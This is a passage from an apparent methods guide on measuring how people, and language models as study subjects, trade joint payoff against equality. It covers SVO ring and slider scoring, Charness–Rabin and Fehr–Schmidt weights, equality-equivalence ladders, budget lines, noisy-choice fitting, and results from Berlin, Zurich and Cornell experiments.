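The model has one parameter for two payoffs, so it cannot weight equality separately. Some items on the circle can still separate joint gain from equality, but only on the side where the two payoffs sum to less than zero. For example, on a circle of radius 100 around zero, one item offers (−50, −87) or (−71, −71). The first option has the larger sum, but the second has no gap between the payoffs. On the opposite side, an item offers (87, 50) or (71, 71), and the second option has both the larger sum and the smaller gap.

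Adding up the choices hides this difference. A strict equality seeker moves towards (71, 71) on one half of the circle and towards (−71, −71) on the other. Over all 24 items these choices cancel exactly, leaving no angle, and the researcher would discard the person as inconsistent. Someone with w = 1/2 and a milder concern for equality still gets 45 degrees, like a pure joint-gain seeker, but with a shorter total vector. A researcher using the ring for this purpose should analyse the separate choices.

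People also answered the ring measure less consistently than the newer slider. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* reports that, among the same participants, 55 per cent gave internally consistent answers on the ring and 98 per cent did on the slider. When people repeated the ring two weeks later, the correlation between their two angles was 0.60.

### The slider's six primary items

Each item on the SVO slider offers nine options instead of two or three. In the six primary items, the options lie on a straight line between two of four points that represent common motives: altruism (50, 100), prosociality (85, 85), individualism (100, 50) and competition (85, 15).

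For the score, the researcher averages what the person allocated to self and to other over the six items, and then calculates

SVO angle = arctan[(mean for other − 50) / (mean for self − 50)]

The table shows what a perfect joint-gain seeker and a perfect equality seeker choose.

| Item | Line of options | Joint-gain seeker | Equality seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (85, 85) to (85, 15) | (85, 85) | (85, 85) |
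| 2 | (85, 15) to (100, 50) | (100, 50) | (100, 50) |
| 3 | (50, 100) to (85, 85) | (85, 85) | (85, 85) |
| 4 | (50, 100) to (85, 15) | (50, 100) | (63, 68) |
| 5 | (100, 50) to (50, 100) | Any option | (75, 75) |
| 6 | (100, 50) to (85, 85) | (85, 85) | (85, 85) |

The equality seeker averages 82.2 for self and 74.7 for the other. Subtracting 50 from each leaves 32.2 and 24.7, which gives an angle of 37.48 degrees. The joint-gain seeker has no single angle, because every option in item 5 has the same sum. Choosing (100, 50) there gives 37.09 degrees, (75, 75) gives 45 and (50, 100) gives 52.91.

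The equality seeker's angle therefore falls inside the joint-gain seeker's range. A joint-gain seeker that breaks the tie in its own favour scores only 0.39 degrees below an equality seeker. No cut-off on the angle can separate the two, so readers of a study that reports only angles cannot tell which motive an agent has. A researcher who has the answers to each item can at least check item 4, where the two types choose differently.

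The angle is useful for other purposes, such as sorting people into broad categories. A perfect altruist scores 61.39 degrees, a perfect individualist between −7.82 and 7.82, and a perfect competitor −16.26. Anyone between 22.45 and 57.15 counts as prosocial. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* reports a correlation of 0.915 between people's angles in two sessions a week apart, and 41 of 46 people stayed in the same category. The angle was only weakly correlated with cooperation (0.24) among 100 people who then played a prisoner's dilemma once.

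The angle does not translate directly into w either. An agent with w = 1 and g = 0 cares only about the other person. Its angle would be 90 degrees on a full circle, but it scores 61.39 degrees on the slider because the six lines cover only part of the plane.

### The slider's nine secondary items

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* adds nine optional items to distinguish prosocial people who seek joint gain from those who seek equality. Each item offers a range of options that passes through the point where both people get the same amount. Someone who seeks equality chooses an option at or near that point, while someone who seeks joint gain chooses the end of the range with the largest combined payoff.

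The researcher scores each answer twice, first by its distance from the equal point and then by its distance from the point with the largest sum. Both distances are normalized, so that long and short lines count alike. The researcher then averages each kind of distance over the items and calculates

index = distance from equality / (distance from equality + distance from largest sum)

An index of 0 means perfect equality seeking and 1 means perfect joint-gain seeking.

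Three of the nine items (8, 11 and 13) are constant-sum tasks, so they provide no evidence about joint gain. The example below leaves them out and expresses each distance as a share of the whole line. The agent has w = 1/2 and g = 0.2. It chooses the equal point in items 7 and 9, where the option with the largest sum has a gap of 30, and chooses the option with the largest sum in the other four items, where that option has a gap of 10.

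| Item | Line of options | Both get, at the equal point | Largest sum | Distance from equality | Distance from largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | (100, 50) to (70, 100) | 81.25 | (70, 100) | 0 | 0.375 |
| 9 | (100, 70) to (50, 100) | 81.25 | (100, 70) | 0 | 0.375 |
| 10 | (100, 70) to (90, 100) | 92.5 | (90, 100) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 12 | (50, 100) to (100, 90) | 91.67 | (100, 90) | 0.167 | 0 |
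| 14 | (100, 90) to (70, 100) | 92.5 | (100, 90) | 0.25 | 0 |
| 15 | (90, 100) to (100, 50) | 91.67 | (90, 100) | 0.167 | 0 |
| Mean | | | | 0.139 | 0.125 |

The index is 0.139 / (0.139 + 0.125), or 0.53. The nine options have whole-number payoffs, so the nearest option may differ slightly from the equal point.

The index makes sense only for prosocial choosers. A selfish agent always takes the end that gives it 100. That end has the largest sum in items 9, 12 and 14, but in items 7, 10 and 15 the largest sum is at the other end. The agent's average distance is 0.5 from equality and 0.5 from the largest sum, so its index is 0.5, and it looks like an even mixture of two goals when it cares for neither. *Measuring Social Value Orientation* therefore calculated the index only for the 79 people who had chosen prosocially throughout. Perfect joint-gain seeking was the most common result among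 them, but slightly more than half were closer to equality.

A study of language models should follow the same rule and report how many runs it left out. It should also report each choice, because an index of 0.53 can come from an agent with a clear threshold, as in the table, or from one that always picks a point about halfway between the equal point and the largest sum.

With the secondary items, the index cannot distinguish a fairly strong concern for equality from an overwhelming one. In the six items above, moving from the largest sum to the equal point reduces the joint gain by only 5 to 7.5, out of 170 or 190, so an agent with w = 1/2 chooses equality in all six once g is above one third. The items also do not separate equality from the lowest-payoff rule. Along every line, one person's gain is the other's loss, so the worse-off person gets the most at the equal point. A test that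 uses these items therefore needs an additional choice like (60, 60) against (65, 95).

### Do prosocial people want both goals?

In 1999 Van Lange proposed that prosocial people pursue both a large joint outcome and equality, meaning a small difference between the payoffs. In the formula, such a person gives weight to the other's payoff and has g above zero. The triple-dominance measure could not test this view because its prosocial option satisfies both goals.

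In 2006 Eek and Gärling published three studies, with a total of 157 students, in which the goals conflicted. They describe the first two in detail in their later chapter. In Study 1 they added a fourth option to each triple-dominance item and raised the number of items from nine to twelve. In the earlier example, the new option was (500, 800), which has the largest sum but gives the chooser less than the other person. Students ranked the four options, and those who ranked the same kind of option first in at least eight items were classified by that kind.

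Earlier results suggested that 55 to 60 per cent of students would rank the new option, which had the largest sum, first if prosocial people wanted the largest joint outcome. None of the 48 students with consistent rankings did; 40 per cent put the equal option first, 43 per cent the individualistic one and 17 per cent the competitive one. Of those who put the equal option first, 21 per cent ranked the largest sum second and 79 per cent ranked the individualistic option second. This counts against Van Lange's view that prosocial people want both equality and a large joint outcome, because such people should choose the largest sum when they cannot have equality.

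More than half of the students who preferred equality ranked (500, 800) last, below (500, 100). This is hard to explain as equality seeking, because (500, 100) has the larger gap, 400 instead of 300. It also gives the other person 700 less at no benefit to the chooser. No values of w between 0 and 1 and g ≥ 0 produce this ranking. These students seem to have disliked being behind.

Eek and Gärling recognized this objection, and in Study 2 they varied who was ahead. Students first took the standard triple-dominance measure. Later they ranked (600, 600), (500, 500) and a third option, which was (700, 600) in half of the tasks and (600, 700) in the other half. The table gives the average ranks for the 23 prosocial students, with 3 the most attractive.

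| Option | Chooser ahead in the unequal option | Other ahead in the unequal option |
|---|---|---|
| (600, 600) | 2.72 | 2.78 |
| (500, 500) | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| (700, 600) or (600, 700) | 1.57 | 1.53 |

Prosocial students on average preferred (600, 600) to (700, 600), even though the unequal option would have put them ahead and given the other person the same amount, which answers the objection. The comparison between (500, 500) and (700, 600) is less secure because their average ranks differ by only 0.14. Choosing (500, 500) makes both people worse off and requires g above 1. The ranks for (700, 600) also varied widely. If about 28 per cent of the rankings had put it first and the rest had put it last, the averages would almost exactly match the middle column. Other mixtures may fit too, but the averages do not rule out a minority who wanted the larger total.

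Study 3 used a modified prisoner's dilemma in which the joint outcome was largest when one player cooperated and the other defected. A joint-gain seeker should therefore do the opposite of their partner. Prosocial students instead matched what they knew or believed their partner had done. This is strong evidence against joint-gain seeking, but it doesn't distinguish equality from reciprocity, because both predict matching.

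The three studies are good evidence that most students classified as prosocial put equality before the total, but they do not show that joint gain never matters to such people. In an earlier experiment, which Eek and Gärling also describe, 11 of 50 students given ordinary instructions chose mainly the option with the largest sum, and 22 chose mainly equality. In another group, which was told that any undistributed points would be destroyed, 17 chose mainly the largest sum and 9 chose mainly equality.

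Eek and Gärling go further and argue that prosocial people want exact equality and do not care about reducing a gap that they cannot close. In a study they presented in 2005, participants chose between a fixed option, such as (400, 200), and one that gave them 300 and let them set the other person's payoff within a range. When the range included 300, prosocial students chose equality in 47 per cent of cases and the fixed option in 27 per cent. When the range was only 100 to 200, they chose the fixed option in 76 per cent of cases, although they could have halved the gap.

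An ordinary dislike of payoff gaps can produce the same pattern. An agent with w = 0.1 and g = 0.6 values (400, 200) at 260, (300, 300) at 300 and (300, 200) at 230, so it gives up 100 to close the gap completely but not to halve it. A fairer test requires less sacrifice for a partial reduction, as in Cunha's 1982 choice between (9, 5) and (8, 6). The agent would take (8, 6), but Cunha's prosocial participants preferred (9, 5), which supports Eek and Gärling. However, Cunha tested different people, and some of them may have disliked gaps too little to make even that sacrifice. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to give the same people both kinds of choice and vary how much they must give up.

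## Estimating how much joint gain is given up for equality

By varying how much joint gain an agent must give up for a more equal division, researchers can estimate the most it will give up to make the payoff gap one unit smaller. Two weights are enough to calculate this amount. The weights also predict choices the agent has not yet made, so researchers can use those choices to test the estimate.

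### One weight on each side of equality

Charness and Rabin describe a chooser by the weight it gives to the other person's payoff, and let this weight depend on who has more. The weight is ρ (rho) when the chooser is ahead and σ (sigma) when the chooser is behind:

Ahead: U = (1 − ρ)·own + ρ·other

Behind: U = (1 − σ)·own + σ·other

The formula used so far, U = (1 − w)·own + w·other − g·gap, has the same form once the gap is written out. The gap is own − other when the chooser is ahead and other − own when the chooser is behind, so

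Ahead: U = (1 − w − g)·own + (w + g)·other

Behind: U = (1 − w + g)·own + (w − g)·other

Therefore ρ = w + g and σ = w − g. Adding the two equations gives w = (ρ + σ)/2, and subtracting the second from the first gives g = (ρ − σ)/2. An agent with ρ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2 has w = 0.4 and g = 0.2.

If the chooser is ahead in every item, a test can estimate only ρ, and ρ = 0.6 fits both w = 0.5 with g = 0.1 and w = 0.1 with g = 0.5. The test therefore also needs items in which the chooser is behind, to separate w from g.

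The price of equality follows from the same weights. Rewriting the two formulas in terms of the joint gain S and the gap G gives

Ahead: U = S/2 − (2ρ − 1)·G/2

Behind: U = S/2 − (1 − 2σ)·G/2

The agent will give up at most 2ρ − 1 units of joint gain per unit of gap removed when it is ahead, and at most 1 − 2σ when it is behind. These rates average ρ − σ, or 2g. With ρ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2, the rates are 0.2 and 0.6, so the agent will give up at most 8 units of joint gain to close a gap of 40 when ahead and 24 when behind. If the alternative is (60, 60), it refuses (80, 40) but takes (85, 45), and refuses (50, 90) but takes (55, 95).

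The average matters because a selfish agent can appear to value equality in items where it is behind, when it is only protecting its own payoff. For each unit of equality, it gives up 1 unit of joint gain when behind and −1 when ahead. The average is zero, which is correct for an agent that does not care about the gap.

| Motive | ρ | σ | w | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
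| Joint gain | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Other's payoff | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lowest-payoff rule | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Equality | Very large | Very negative | Any value | Very large |

Agents with the same published label can differ in these ways. Charness and Rabin use "social-welfare preferences" for choosers whose weights are both positive, with ρ at least as large as σ. An agent with ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1 fits this label, but its g is 0.4, so it will give up as much as 0.8 units of joint gain to reduce the gap by one unit, whether it is ahead or behind. Readers need ρ and σ as well as the label to tell whether an agent seeks joint gain.

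### The Fehr–Schmidt model

Many studies of fairness, including some of language models, use the model that Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, published in 1999. Its two penalties for inequality, β when ahead and α when behind, enter as follows:

Ahead: U = own − β·(own − other)

Behind: U = own − α·(other − own)

Fehr and Schmidt assume that 0 ≤ β < 1 and that α ≥ β, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. Someone with α = 4 who is behind would give up a dollar if this cost the other person $1.25.

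In the terms above, ρ = β and σ = −α. The weight an agent puts on the other's payoff when behind, σ, is therefore zero or negative, and w = (β − α)/2 is never above zero. A joint-gain seeker has w = 1/2, so no permitted values of α and β can describe one.

The model also cannot describe someone who accepts less money and ends up behind in order to raise the total. Many of Charness and Rabin's participants did this when they chose (375, 750) over (400, 400). In the model, the first option is worth 375 − 375α to the chooser, which is below 400 for every permitted α. A chooser in the model can accept being behind if it earns them more money. For example, a chooser with α below 1/6 prefers (65, 95) to (60, 60).

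The model makes a sharp prediction about constant-sum tasks. Suppose the chooser divides a total T and gives away x, which is at most half. Then

U = (T − x) − β(T − 2x) = (1 − β)T + (2β − 1)x

If β is above 1/2, the chooser gives exactly half, because each unit given away raises U until the payoffs are equal, and giving more would lower the chooser's payoff and put it behind. If β is below 1/2, it gives nothing. Fehr and Schmidt themselves call this prediction too extreme. In one experiment they cite, about 60 per cent of people gave something but less than half. They suggest a curved penalty, under which each further unit of advantage reduces U by more than the last.

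A curved penalty may improve the fit, but even a good fit provides no evidence about joint gain, because every division has the same total.

### Ladders that need no formula

The two ladders described earlier make up Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test. The test is designed to find where a chooser is indifferent between an equal option and an unequal one, both when the unequal option puts the chooser behind and when it puts the chooser ahead. The equal option is always (10, 10). In the table, k is how much of its own payoff the chooser gives up by taking the unequal option when behind, or by refusing it when ahead. The first five rows are Kerschbamer's original ladders, and the last three extend them.

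| k | Chooser behind | Chooser ahead | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | (12, 13) | (8, 7) | −2 |
| −1 | (11, 13) | (9, 7) | −0.5 |
| 0 | (10, 13) | (10, 7) | 0 |
| 1 | (9, 13) | (11, 7) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (8, 13) | (12, 7) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (7, 13) | (13, 7) | 0.5 |
| 4 | (6, 13) | (14, 7) | 0.571 |
| 5 | (5, 13) | (15, 7) | 0.625 |

The threshold is k/(k + 3), because the other person gains or loses 3 while the chooser gives up k. The chooser takes the option in the second column if σ is at least the threshold, and refuses the option in the third column if ρ is above it.

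An agent with ρ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2 takes (10, 13) but refuses (9, 13), which implies that σ is at least 0 and below 0.25. It refuses (14, 7) but takes (15, 7), which implies that ρ is above 0.571 and at most 0.625. Together, these ranges imply that w is between about 0.29 and 0.44 and g is between about 0.16 and 0.31.

The extra rows are necessary for measuring joint-gain seeking. The highest threshold in the original ladders is 0.4, so the test shows only that both of a joint-gain seeker's weights are at least 0.4. An agent with ρ = 0.9 and σ = 0.45 makes the same ten choices as a joint-gain seeker, although its g is 0.225.

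The test's main advantage is that the signs of the weights do not depend on a particular formula for U. Someone who takes (9, 13) over (10, 10) gives up 1 to help a person who ends up ahead, whether or not U is linear. The test is also short, and Holzmeister and Kerschbamer (2019) provide a ready-made version in *oTree* for computer experiments. The test suits a first classification of a model that answers consistently.

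Kerschbamer lists several drawbacks. The switching points give ranges instead of exact values, the test has no measure of uncertainty, and the results can depend on the size of the gap. One chooser may be more generous than another when the gap is small and less generous when it is large. If researchers want to relate the results to behaviour in another experiment, Kerschbamer therefore advises using similar payoffs in both. This advice also implies that a language model that will divide budgets with large gaps should be tested on similarly large gaps.

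### Budget lines with a changing price

Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, let people choose how much to give and varied what giving cost. According to Capraro and colleagues, the cost of giving the other person one token ranged from 0.25 to 3 tokens. The possible divisions at each price form a budget line. Andreoni and Miller described many of their participants with the formula

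U = [a·ownʳ + (1 − a)·otherʳ]^(1/r)

Here a is the weight on the chooser's own payoff and r is the curvature, which determines how readily the chooser trades a more even division for a larger total. When a = 1/2 and r = 1, the chooser seeks joint gain. As r becomes very negative, the chooser follows the lowest-payoff rule. The table shows how many of 100 tokens a chooser with a = 1/2 gives up.

| Curvature r | Giving one token costs 0.25 | Costs 1 | Costs 3 |
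|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (joint gain) | 100 | Any amount | 0 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| Close to 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| −1 | 33 | 50 | 63 |
| Very negative (lowest payoff) | 20 | 50 | 75 |

When the recipient gets more for each token given up, a chooser with positive r gives up more tokens and one with negative r gives up fewer. A constant-sum task includes only the middle column, where everyone with r below 1 makes the same choice, so the curvature cannot be estimated from it.

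Budget lines are useful for measuring how strongly an agent responds to what it must give up to help, because each answer is an amount and carries more information than a choice between two options. They also make it possible to check whether an agent's choices are consistent before any fitting. If an agent chose division A when it could have had B, it should not choose B on another line where A was available with tokens to spare. Andreoni and Miller ran this kind of check on people's choices.

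The half-and-half habit described earlier fits the formula perfectly with a = 1/2 and r close to 0, so it looks like a real preference. The formula also always assigns more value to a higher payoff for either person, so it cannot describe an agent that would take (0, 0) over (200, 800). A researcher who suspects such a strong aversion to unequal payoffs should use choices that the ρ and σ formula can describe.

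Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, object more broadly that when choosers have a payoff of their own, separating self-interest from fairness takes strong assumptions about the shape of the formula. They also note that Nax and co-authors failed to replicate a 2015 study by Fisman and co-authors, in which Yale law students divided money this way, and that Nax's team suggested differences in procedure might explain the original result.

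Preuss and colleagues instead had third parties decide how two workers would share earnings that started at $6 for one and nothing for the other. In one version, each dollar taken from the first worker gave the second only 50 cents, so making the payoffs equal left $2 each and reduced the total from $6 to $4. An outside chooser with U = sum/2 − g·gap prefers this equal split to the starting one if g is above 1/6. Self-interest cannot affect the estimate of g, but a model may weigh equality differently when it has a payoff of its own, so a researcher interested in such cases would need to test them directly.

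### Fitting noisy choices

Language models may give different answers to the same item. Random-utility fitting allows for this by assuming that the agent usually picks the option with the higher U but makes more mistakes when the two values are close. Charness and Rabin used this rule:

Probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + exp[−λ(U_A − U_B)])

The precision λ (lambda) measures how sensitive choices are to differences in U. Consider an agent with ρ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2 choosing between (50, 90) and (60, 60). The first option is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 90 = 58 and the second is worth 60. If λ = 0.5, the agent takes the unequal option with probability 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27. If λ = 0, the probability is 0.5, and if λ = 5, it is less than one in 20,000.

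To fit the rule, a computer searches for the values of ρ, σ and λ that make the agent's whole record of choices most likely. The precision, λ, depends on the unit of payment. Dividing every payoff by ten makes λ ten times as large, so values of λ from studies with different payoff scales are not directly comparable.

Kerschbamer recommends this approach when choices are inconsistent or the test uses several gap sizes. It lets researchers keep inconsistent choosers in the sample, and it provides standard errors. However, it can fail in ways that are particularly likely with language models.

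#### The same answer every time

λ has no finite estimate for an agent that never varies its answers. Suppose the agent in the example answers the earlier ladder with a gap of 40 and makes the same choice at each step on every run. Its choices place ρ between 0.5 and 0.625 and σ between 0.125 and 0.25. Any weights inside those ranges reproduce every choice, so the fit keeps improving as λ grows. The software may return an arbitrary large value or report an error.

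The researcher should then report the ranges: w is between about 0.31 and 0.44, and g is between 0.125 and 0.25. Repeating the same items does not narrow these ranges, but adding steps does. For example, if the agent also refuses (82, 42), ρ must be above 0.55.

An agent that takes (60, 60) at every step is even harder to measure. Refusing (105, 65) shows that ρ is above 1.125, and refusing (65, 105) shows that σ is below −0.125. So g is above 0.625, but g has no upper limit and w could have any value. Some fitting methods give a finite answer by penalizing extreme weights. The estimate of g then depends partly on the penalty, so the study must state the penalty used.

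#### Noise that looks like indifference

A model that chooses each option half the time may value them equally or may be answering at random. If the experimenter varies the order of the options, the model may also be always picking the first one. The experimenter cannot distinguish these cases with a single item.

A ladder can usually distinguish an indifferent agent from a random one. An indifferent agent chooses each option about half the time only near its threshold and makes clear choices further away, while a random agent stays near 50 per cent throughout. If the agent is also near 50 per cent on the easy agreement items, λ is close to zero and its choices provide little information about either weight.

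An even split can also arise when a model seeks joint gain under one wording of the prompt and equality under another. Pooling the answers may then produce moderate weights that describe its choices under neither wording. Charness and Rabin warn that random error is only a crude substitute for real differences between people. Researchers should fit each model and prompt separately before combining them. With enough data, they can also fit a finite mixture, which estimates several sets of weights and the share of choosers each set describes.

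#### A formula that assumes the result

Charness and Rabin fitted several versions of their formula to the same 903 choices. When they required ρ and σ to be equal, the shared weight was 0.212. That requirement makes g zero, so this version could not have detected a concern for equality. When they let the two weights differ, they estimated ρ at 0.423 and σ at −0.014, which makes g about 0.22, and the fit was much better. When they set ρ to zero, σ rose to 0.118 because the estimate then included generosity that people showed mainly when ahead.

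The Fehr–Schmidt formula can mislead in the opposite direction. A joint-gain seeker has ρ = σ = 1/2. If the researcher only requires α and β to be zero or more, a fit to the agent's choices will tend towards β = 0.5 and α = 0. The agent then looks as if it dislikes being ahead, although it ignores the gap. An estimate at the limit of its allowed range, such as α = 0 here, is a reason to refit the model without that limit.

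### What a study should report

A study should report both ρ and σ, or both w and g, because readers cannot tell from one weight alone how much joint gain the agent would give up. It should also report how often the agent chose each option in every item, so readers can fit other formulas.

Each weight needs a confidence interval. If the standard errors are 0.04 for ρ and 0.06 for σ, and the two estimates are independent, the standard error of g is √(0.04² + 0.06²)/2, or about 0.036. An estimate of 0.2 then has a 95 per cent interval from about 0.13 to 0.27. The two estimates may be correlated, because a single λ often applies to both sides, so the calculation should include their covariance.

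Treating repeated answers as independent can make the intervals around the estimated weights misleadingly narrow. Charness and Rabin also checked their comparisons of theories by counting all of one person's choices as a single observation, because each participant made up to eight choices. Running one item many times gives little evidence about whether the weights hold for other payoffs or wordings. Repeating the fit on random samples of items and prompt versions, with all the answers to each kept together, gives a better interval.

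The weights should also predict choices that the researcher did not use to estimate them. For example, the researcher can estimate the weights from gaps of 40 and predict choices with gaps of 20, or estimate them from ladders and predict choices on budget lines. These tests are more informative than holding back some repetitions of the same items, because a model that always answers an item the same way will pass that test under almost any formula. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a similar test for people, which estimates each person's weights in one experiment and predicts that person's behaviour in others.

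Researchers should test rival explanations of an agent's choices on the same held-out items. The rivals should include self-interest, the lowest-payoff rule and simple habits such as picking the first option or the largest number. As in the Zürich experiment, counting compatible choices favours theories that often allow more than one answer. In Charness and Rabin's dictator choices, inequality aversion was compatible with 75 per cent of all choices but only 46 per cent of those where it allowed a single answer. For social-welfare preferences, the figures were 97 and 87 per cent.

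A formula that predicts choices better than its rivals may still predict them poorly. Across the 903 choices, Charness and Rabin's formula with both weights free assigned an average probability (geometric mean) of about 0.56 to the option people chose, compared with 0.52 for self-interest and 0.50 for a coin toss. Those choices came from many people, and some followed another player's move, so one pair of weights was unlikely to fit them all. For a single language model answering decomposed games, an average that close to 0.50 would mean the weights explain little of its choices.

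## What people choose when joint gain and equality conflict

Researchers often judge a language model's choices by comparing them with people's, but people differ widely in how they trade joint gain against equality. In Eek and Gärling's first study, none of the students with consistent rankings put the largest total first. In one Berlin experiment, however, 60 per cent of students chose the largest total over a more equal division. The two experiments differed in payoffs, roles and participants, each of which can change the result.

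### Three-person divisions in Berlin

*Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (Engelmann and Strobel, 2004) reports the Berlin experiment, run with 586 students in introductory economics classes. In most treatments, each student chose one of three ways to divide money among three people. A random draw then assigned the roles, and a student's choice counted only if the draw made that student the chooser.

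Of the three payoff gaps among three people, the Fehr–Schmidt model and the table below include only the two that involve the chooser. Payoffs are in Deutschmarks, worth about half a dollar each, with the chooser's payoff listed first. Treatments F and E had 68 students each, and the other treatments had 30 each.

| Treatment | A: largest total | B | C: smallest total | Smallest gaps | Lowest-payoff rule | Chose A, B, C (%) |
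|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | (5.6, 8.2, 4.6) | (5.6, 8.8, 3.6) | (5.6, 9.4, 2.6) | A | A | 84, 10, 6 |
| E | (6.4, 9.4, 2.6) | (6.4, 8.4, 3.2) | (6.4, 7.4, 3.8) | C | C | 40, 24, 37 |
| N | (8, 16, 5) | (8, 13, 3) | (8, 10, 1) | C | A | 70, 27, 3 |
| R | (12, 11, 2) | (12, 8, 3) | (12, 5, 4) | A | C | 27, 20, 53 |
| P | (4, 14, 5) | (4, 11, 6) | (4, 8, 7) | C | No difference | 60, 7, 33 |
| Ey | (9, 21, 3) | (9, 17, 4) | (9, 13, 5) | C | C | 40, 23, 37 |

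Joint gain mattered to these students. In F and E, one option narrows the gaps and helps the poorest person. When that option also had the largest total, 84 per cent chose it, compared with 37 per cent when it had the smallest. In N, narrowing the gaps helped nobody and left the other two people with less. Nine of the 30 students still narrowed them, but only one chose the option with the smallest gaps. In a version of N where the chooser had to give up 2 of 9 marks to produce the largest total, 77 per cent still did so.

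The lowest-payoff rule explains why most students in R gave up joint gain. Option C raises the poorest person's payoff from 2 to 4, although it widens the gaps between the chooser and the others. But C also nearly closes the gap between the other two people, so a student who wanted the smallest sum of all three gaps would choose it too. In P, the chooser is always the poorest person and gets 4 under every option, so the lowest-payoff rule doesn't favor any of them. Eighteen students chose the largest total and ten chose the smallest gaps.

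Engelmann and Strobel also pooled the choices in a regression. Each extra mark in the total multiplied the odds of choosing an option by about 1.23, and each extra mark for the worst-off person multiplied them by about 1.49. The gaps between the chooser's payoff and the others' had no significant effect, but this result is fragile because the variables satisfy an exact equation: the chooser's leads over the others minus the others' leads over the chooser equal three times the chooser's payoff minus the total. A regression cannot estimate all four effects at once, so the researcher has to leave one variable out. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2005), in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, report that leaving out a different variable makes the effect of the total insignificant. The choice shares in the table are better evidence because they do not depend on which variable is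 left out.

### Economics students and other people

Fehr and colleagues also objected that the Berlin participants had chosen to study economics or business, and that first-semester courses teach that a larger total is desirable. They therefore repeated P and Ey with other groups, whose members knew in advance that they were the choosers. The table gives the percentage of each group that chose the largest total (A) and the percentage that chose the smallest gaps (C).

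| Group | People | P: A | P: C | Ey: A | Ey: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin, economics and business | 30 per treatment | 60 | 33 | 40 | 37 |
| Munich, economics and business | 109 | 58 | 28 | 66 | 23 |
| Zurich, economics and business | 58 | 53 | 31 | 53 | 31 |
| Munich, other subjects | 83 | 25 | 54 | 27 | 58 |
| Zurich, other college students | 36 | 22 | 56 | Not run | Not run |
| Zurich, law and medical students and bank employees | 162 | 33 | 52 | 38 | 48 |

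Across the new experiments, economics and business students were about 25 percentage points less likely than other participants to choose C. Women were about 10 points more likely than men to choose it. Political views had no detectable effect in the Zurich sample whose participants reported them.

Fehr and colleagues published their criticism in the *American Economic Review* in 2006, and Engelmann and Strobel replied in the same issue. The Berlin students in the original experiment were in the first weeks of their first economics course, so teaching had little time to influence them, which limits one part of the objection. The difference more likely comes from who chooses to study economics.

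The replications are strong evidence that joint-gain seeking is less common outside economics, but weaker evidence that non-economists want equality. In P, the chooser is the poorest of the three, so a competitive person also picks C, because it reduces the others' lead. In Ey, equality seekers, competitive people and followers of the lowest-payoff rule all have reason to pick C.

Doing another task first can also change what people choose. When economics students first played an ultimatum game, the share choosing the largest total fell by 25 percentage points in Ey and 15 in P. Fehr and colleagues suggest that the bargaining led students to see the others as opponents, though they say the result needs confirmation.

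### With and without a personal stake

Choosers in these experiments received a payoff themselves, even when it was the same in every option. Preuss and colleagues instead used third parties with no payoff of their own. Each of 271 MBA students at Cornell University decided how much of a winning worker's $6 should go to the loser. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which here is the payoff gap divided by the total.

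When a coin flip picked the winner and redistribution was free, the MBA students left an average Gini coefficient of 0.43, compared with a pooled figure of 0.29 for four representative US samples. When the winner had completed more work, the figures were closer, at 0.61 and 0.57. When half of the redistributed money was lost, the MBA students' coin-flip figure rose by 0.21. Such costs typically have no statistically detectable effect in representative US samples.

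The MBA students' response to cost suggests that joint gain mattered to them, but neither joint gain nor equality explains their choices when redistribution was free. The total was always $6 in that case, so a Gini of 0.43 means an average gap of about $2.60. Under the formula used so far, an outsider with any g above zero would split the money equally, and one with g = 0 would be indifferent. Many students must have cared about something else, such as letting a winner keep part of a prize.

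Preuss and colleagues' classification of the students supports this explanation. Ten per cent were egalitarians, who equalize earnings whatever the source of the inequality, 23 per cent were libertarians, who leave earnings alone, and 23 per cent were meritocrats, who equalize differences due to luck but not performance. The remaining 44 per cent fitted none of these types. Many of them redistributed more after a coin flip than after a contest of performance, but still left the lucky winner ahead. Anyone testing a model should therefore tell it where the money came from, or that nobody has earned it.

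Experiments with a personal stake seem to give a different picture of elite students. In the study by Fisman and co-authors, Yale law students put more weight on their own payoff and favoured efficiency over altruism. The MBA students, with nothing to gain, favoured efficiency over equality. Because the two experiments tested different students on different trade-offs, the contrast does not show how much a stake changes a person's choices. A failed replication of the Yale result makes the comparison more uncertain.

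When people's own payoffs are at stake, a study can overestimate how much they care about joint gain. Preuss and colleagues cite evidence that people use inefficiency as an excuse for selfishness. Someone who keeps money when giving would shrink the total may seem concerned about the total while mainly protecting their own payoff.

### Time to think

How long people have to decide may also affect which aim they follow. In *Deliberation favours social efficiency by making people disregard their relative shares*, Capraro, Corgnet and colleagues (2016) asked people in the US and India to make six choices between ways of allocating real money to themselves and one anonymous participant. They classified each person's motive both by fitting a version of the Fehr–Schmidt model and by counting the choices that matched each motive.

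First, 192 people answered without a time limit and took a test in which each question had an intuitive but wrong answer. People with higher scores were more likely to be joint-gain seekers and less likely to be equality seekers or competitive. These relationships were significant under both methods, except that in India the relationship between scores and equality seeking disappeared when the researchers counted choices.

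In the second part, 160 people had to answer within five seconds and 156 had to wait at least 15 seconds. Joint-gain seekers were more common among those who waited, again under both methods (p < 0.01). Equality seekers were significantly less common among those who waited only when the researchers fitted the model. Among the 100 people with no experience of similar experiments, the effect of waiting on joint-gain seeking remained significant under the model but not when the researchers counted choices (p = 0.17).

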